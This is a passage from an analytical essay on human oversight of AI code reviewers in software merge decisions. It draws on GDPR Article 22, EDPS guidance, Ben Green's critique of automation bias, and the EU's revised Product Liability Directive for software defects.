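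Article 22 of the GDPR normally doesn't apply to a merge decision, because that decision is about code. But it may apply to decisions the merged code makes. If an engineer carefully reviews a bank's loan software, a person has helped set the rules, but no one has considered the individual applicant. The bank can't use the engineer's approval to show that a person was involved in rejecting the loan.

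The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a decision is in effect automated if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone and apply safeguards to match.

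One of its examples is the algorithm that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups, each entitled to different help. Advisers had the formal power to change a person's group, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to use that power, and some local managers discouraged or even forbade its use. A company could similarly discourage its reviewers from blocking changes, even without a written rule, if they have to explain the delay whenever they block a change but never have to explain an approval.

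### Three kinds of gate

These tests give different results for three kinds of human involvement in merge decisions: a person who studies each change carefully, a person who approves changes without really reviewing them, and a person who sets the risk rules for an AI reviewer and later audits a sample of what it approved. Article 22 is only an analogy here.

| | Careful reader | Rubber stamp | Rule-setter who audits |
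|---|---|---|---|
| Does the person make the outcome respond to human reasons? | Yes, for problems they can recognise | No | Yes, if the rules sort changes correctly |
| Who understands enough to answer for it? | The reader | Perhaps whoever designed the gate | The rule-setter |
| More than a token gesture for each change? | Yes | No | No, since nobody reads most changes |

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions allow the rule-setter to have meaningful control over thousands of changes they never see, but under the logic of Article 22, the decision to merge those changes is solely automated. The difference makes sense because data protection law gives an individual applicant, unlike a pull request, a claim to someone's attention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's broader test therefore seems more suitable for merges.

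Careful human reviewers are harder to recognise than the table suggests. Serious defects are so rare that a perfect reviewer approves almost as many changes as someone who approves everything. Yet Green points out that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is automated. As the AI reviewer improves, a diligent person will agree with it more often and so, by that measure, look more like someone who accepts its verdicts without checking.

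Frequent disagreement isn't a good sign either. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises against using a system if people often have to step in to keep it from doing harm. The checklist also includes better measures than the override rate. An organisation can plant errors and record how accurately and quickly people respond, or occasionally test how they decide without the machine's help. It can also limit the workload for each shift and protect anyone who halts the system from reprisals. The checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a legal standard, but most of it would suit a software team.

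The EDPS gives 10% as an example of the share of decisions to audit. Suppose an AI approves 1,000 changes a month and the rule-setter reads 100 of them. If one change in 500 contains a serious defect and the rule-setter catches a fifth of the defects they see, they will find one about every two years, which makes the audit nearly useless as a filter for bugs.

Random sampling is much better at checking the rules. If 5% of the changes that the AI treated as low-risk touched payments, a random sample of 100 would include at least one more than 99% of the time. The rule-setter could then correct the rule, although some of those changes would already be running. The sample should also include changes that the AI refused, to check for false alarms.

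### Green's objection, and the replies

Ben Green thinks that oversight rules of this kind wrongly assume people can oversee algorithms well, when research suggests they do it badly. Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on how governments use algorithms, and thought all of them relied on this assumption. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

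Automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check the machine's work. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more. When people do overrule an algorithm, they often make the result worse. American judges, for example, frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial, and tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. The experiments on AI-assisted review described earlier fit this pattern.

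Green also argues that human oversight protects institutions from blame. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the detective hadn't chosen to buy it. A software company could similarly boast that its AI reviewer beats people, then blame the engineer who approved a bad change.

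One reply is that oversight fails under identifiable conditions, which organisations can fix. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sterz and colleagues, lists four things an overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over their own actions, and intentions that suit the job. The researchers offer the list to both critics and supporters of oversight.

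The list helps explain failures that a rule about authority would miss. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to people on welfare, staff could in theory have stopped wrong notices. But the EDPS describes how management set targets that rewarded issuing more notices. A reviewer whose bonus depends on how many pull requests they clear has the same incentive problem, which training about automation bias will not solve.

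The EDPS accepts most of the criticism but still wants human oversight as one safeguard among several. This is reasonable, but it doesn't fully answer Green, because an organisation can work through a list of good conditions without finding out whether its overseers catch any errors. Article 14 has a similar weakness. It requires makers to enable people to remain aware of automation bias, but it is easier to make people aware of the bias than to get them to resist it.

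Another reply is that merge decisions aren't much like bail decisions. A company can test its reviewers by planting a defect, but nobody can test a judge with a defendant whose future behaviour is already known. Reviewers may also have information that the AI lacks, and blocking a good change usually does little harm. Green's own sources include a case in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

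Green proposes institutional oversight rather than leaving decisions to algorithms. Before using an algorithm in an important decision, a government agency would have to justify the choice in writing, show evidence that any planned human oversight works, and get public approval. The evidence requirement is easy to apply to software. A team would have to show that its reviewers catch planted defects before counting their approval as a safeguard. A person who sets the merge rules might pass this test if their audit results were good, but reviewers who approve changes without checking them would not.

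Public approval is harder to copy because a company's customers don't vote on its merge policy, even though they may bear most of the harm from a bad change. Having to pay for customers' losses can make the company take those losses into account.

### Who pays when software does harm

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers compensate people harmed by defective products, and it treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The original text said "after December 9", but the old directive covers only products launched before that day, so neither directive would have covered a product launched on December 9. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

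An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, or that the law requires.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury or death, damage to property, or loss of data. It excludes purely financial losses, so the online shop's customers couldn't use it to recover their missing cents. If a faulty coding tool deleted someone's family photos, they might have a claim, but the directive doesn't cover files used for work, or property used exclusively for business.

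According to the explanatory recitals of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, software delivered over the internet counts as a product, but source code as such does not. Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt. A volunteer who signs a faulty Linux patch therefore isn't liable under the directive, but a company that builds the faulty code into a phone it sells can be.

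Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if it came from a software update under their control. This matters to a company that merges changes every day, since each change may create a defect in a product that was safe when the customer bought it. Products already on sale before the new rules apply mostly stay under the old ones, though a substantial modification can count as putting a new product on the market.

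### What a human approval changes

Suppose a company sells a smart heater in 2027, and a software update makes it overheat and burn down a family's kitchen. Under the directive, the family's claim against the company is the same whether an AI approved the update alone, an engineer clicked "approve" without looking, or an engineer read every line and missed the fault.

The engineer's care does not give the company a defence either. A manufacturer can avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, unless the country concerned has removed this defence. But according to the recitals, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company itself knew. If an available AI reviewer would have found the fault, the company would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered it. Better AI reviewers may therefore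 make this defence harder to use, particularly for companies that rely on people alone.

The review records could still matter in court. If the family presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the AI's report and the engineer's comments. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the heater was defective, though the company can try to prove otherwise. The court makes the same presumption if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once Article 14 applies, a high-risk system without a working override might break such a rule.

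A human approval is more likely to matter when someone claims that the company was negligent, because a court can ask whether the company took reasonable care. A real human review would be evidence that it did, while a ten-second approval of a change that the AI had flagged as dangerous could be evidence that it did not. The directive leaves negligence claims to national law, and they may cover losses that it excludes. The European Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people bring evidence in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in February 2025, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports no successor.

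Strict product liability also avoids one of Green's concerns. The injured family will ordinarily claim against the manufacturer, which can't redirect the claim to the engineer whose name is on the approval. The manufacturer may still treat that engineer unfairly in its own investigation, but it has to pay the family either way.

The company now bears more of the harm to its users, so a serious defect causes it a larger loss (L in the formula for when a human merge gate pays for itself). That strengthens the case for human review, but only where reviewers catch dangerous defects that the AI misses.
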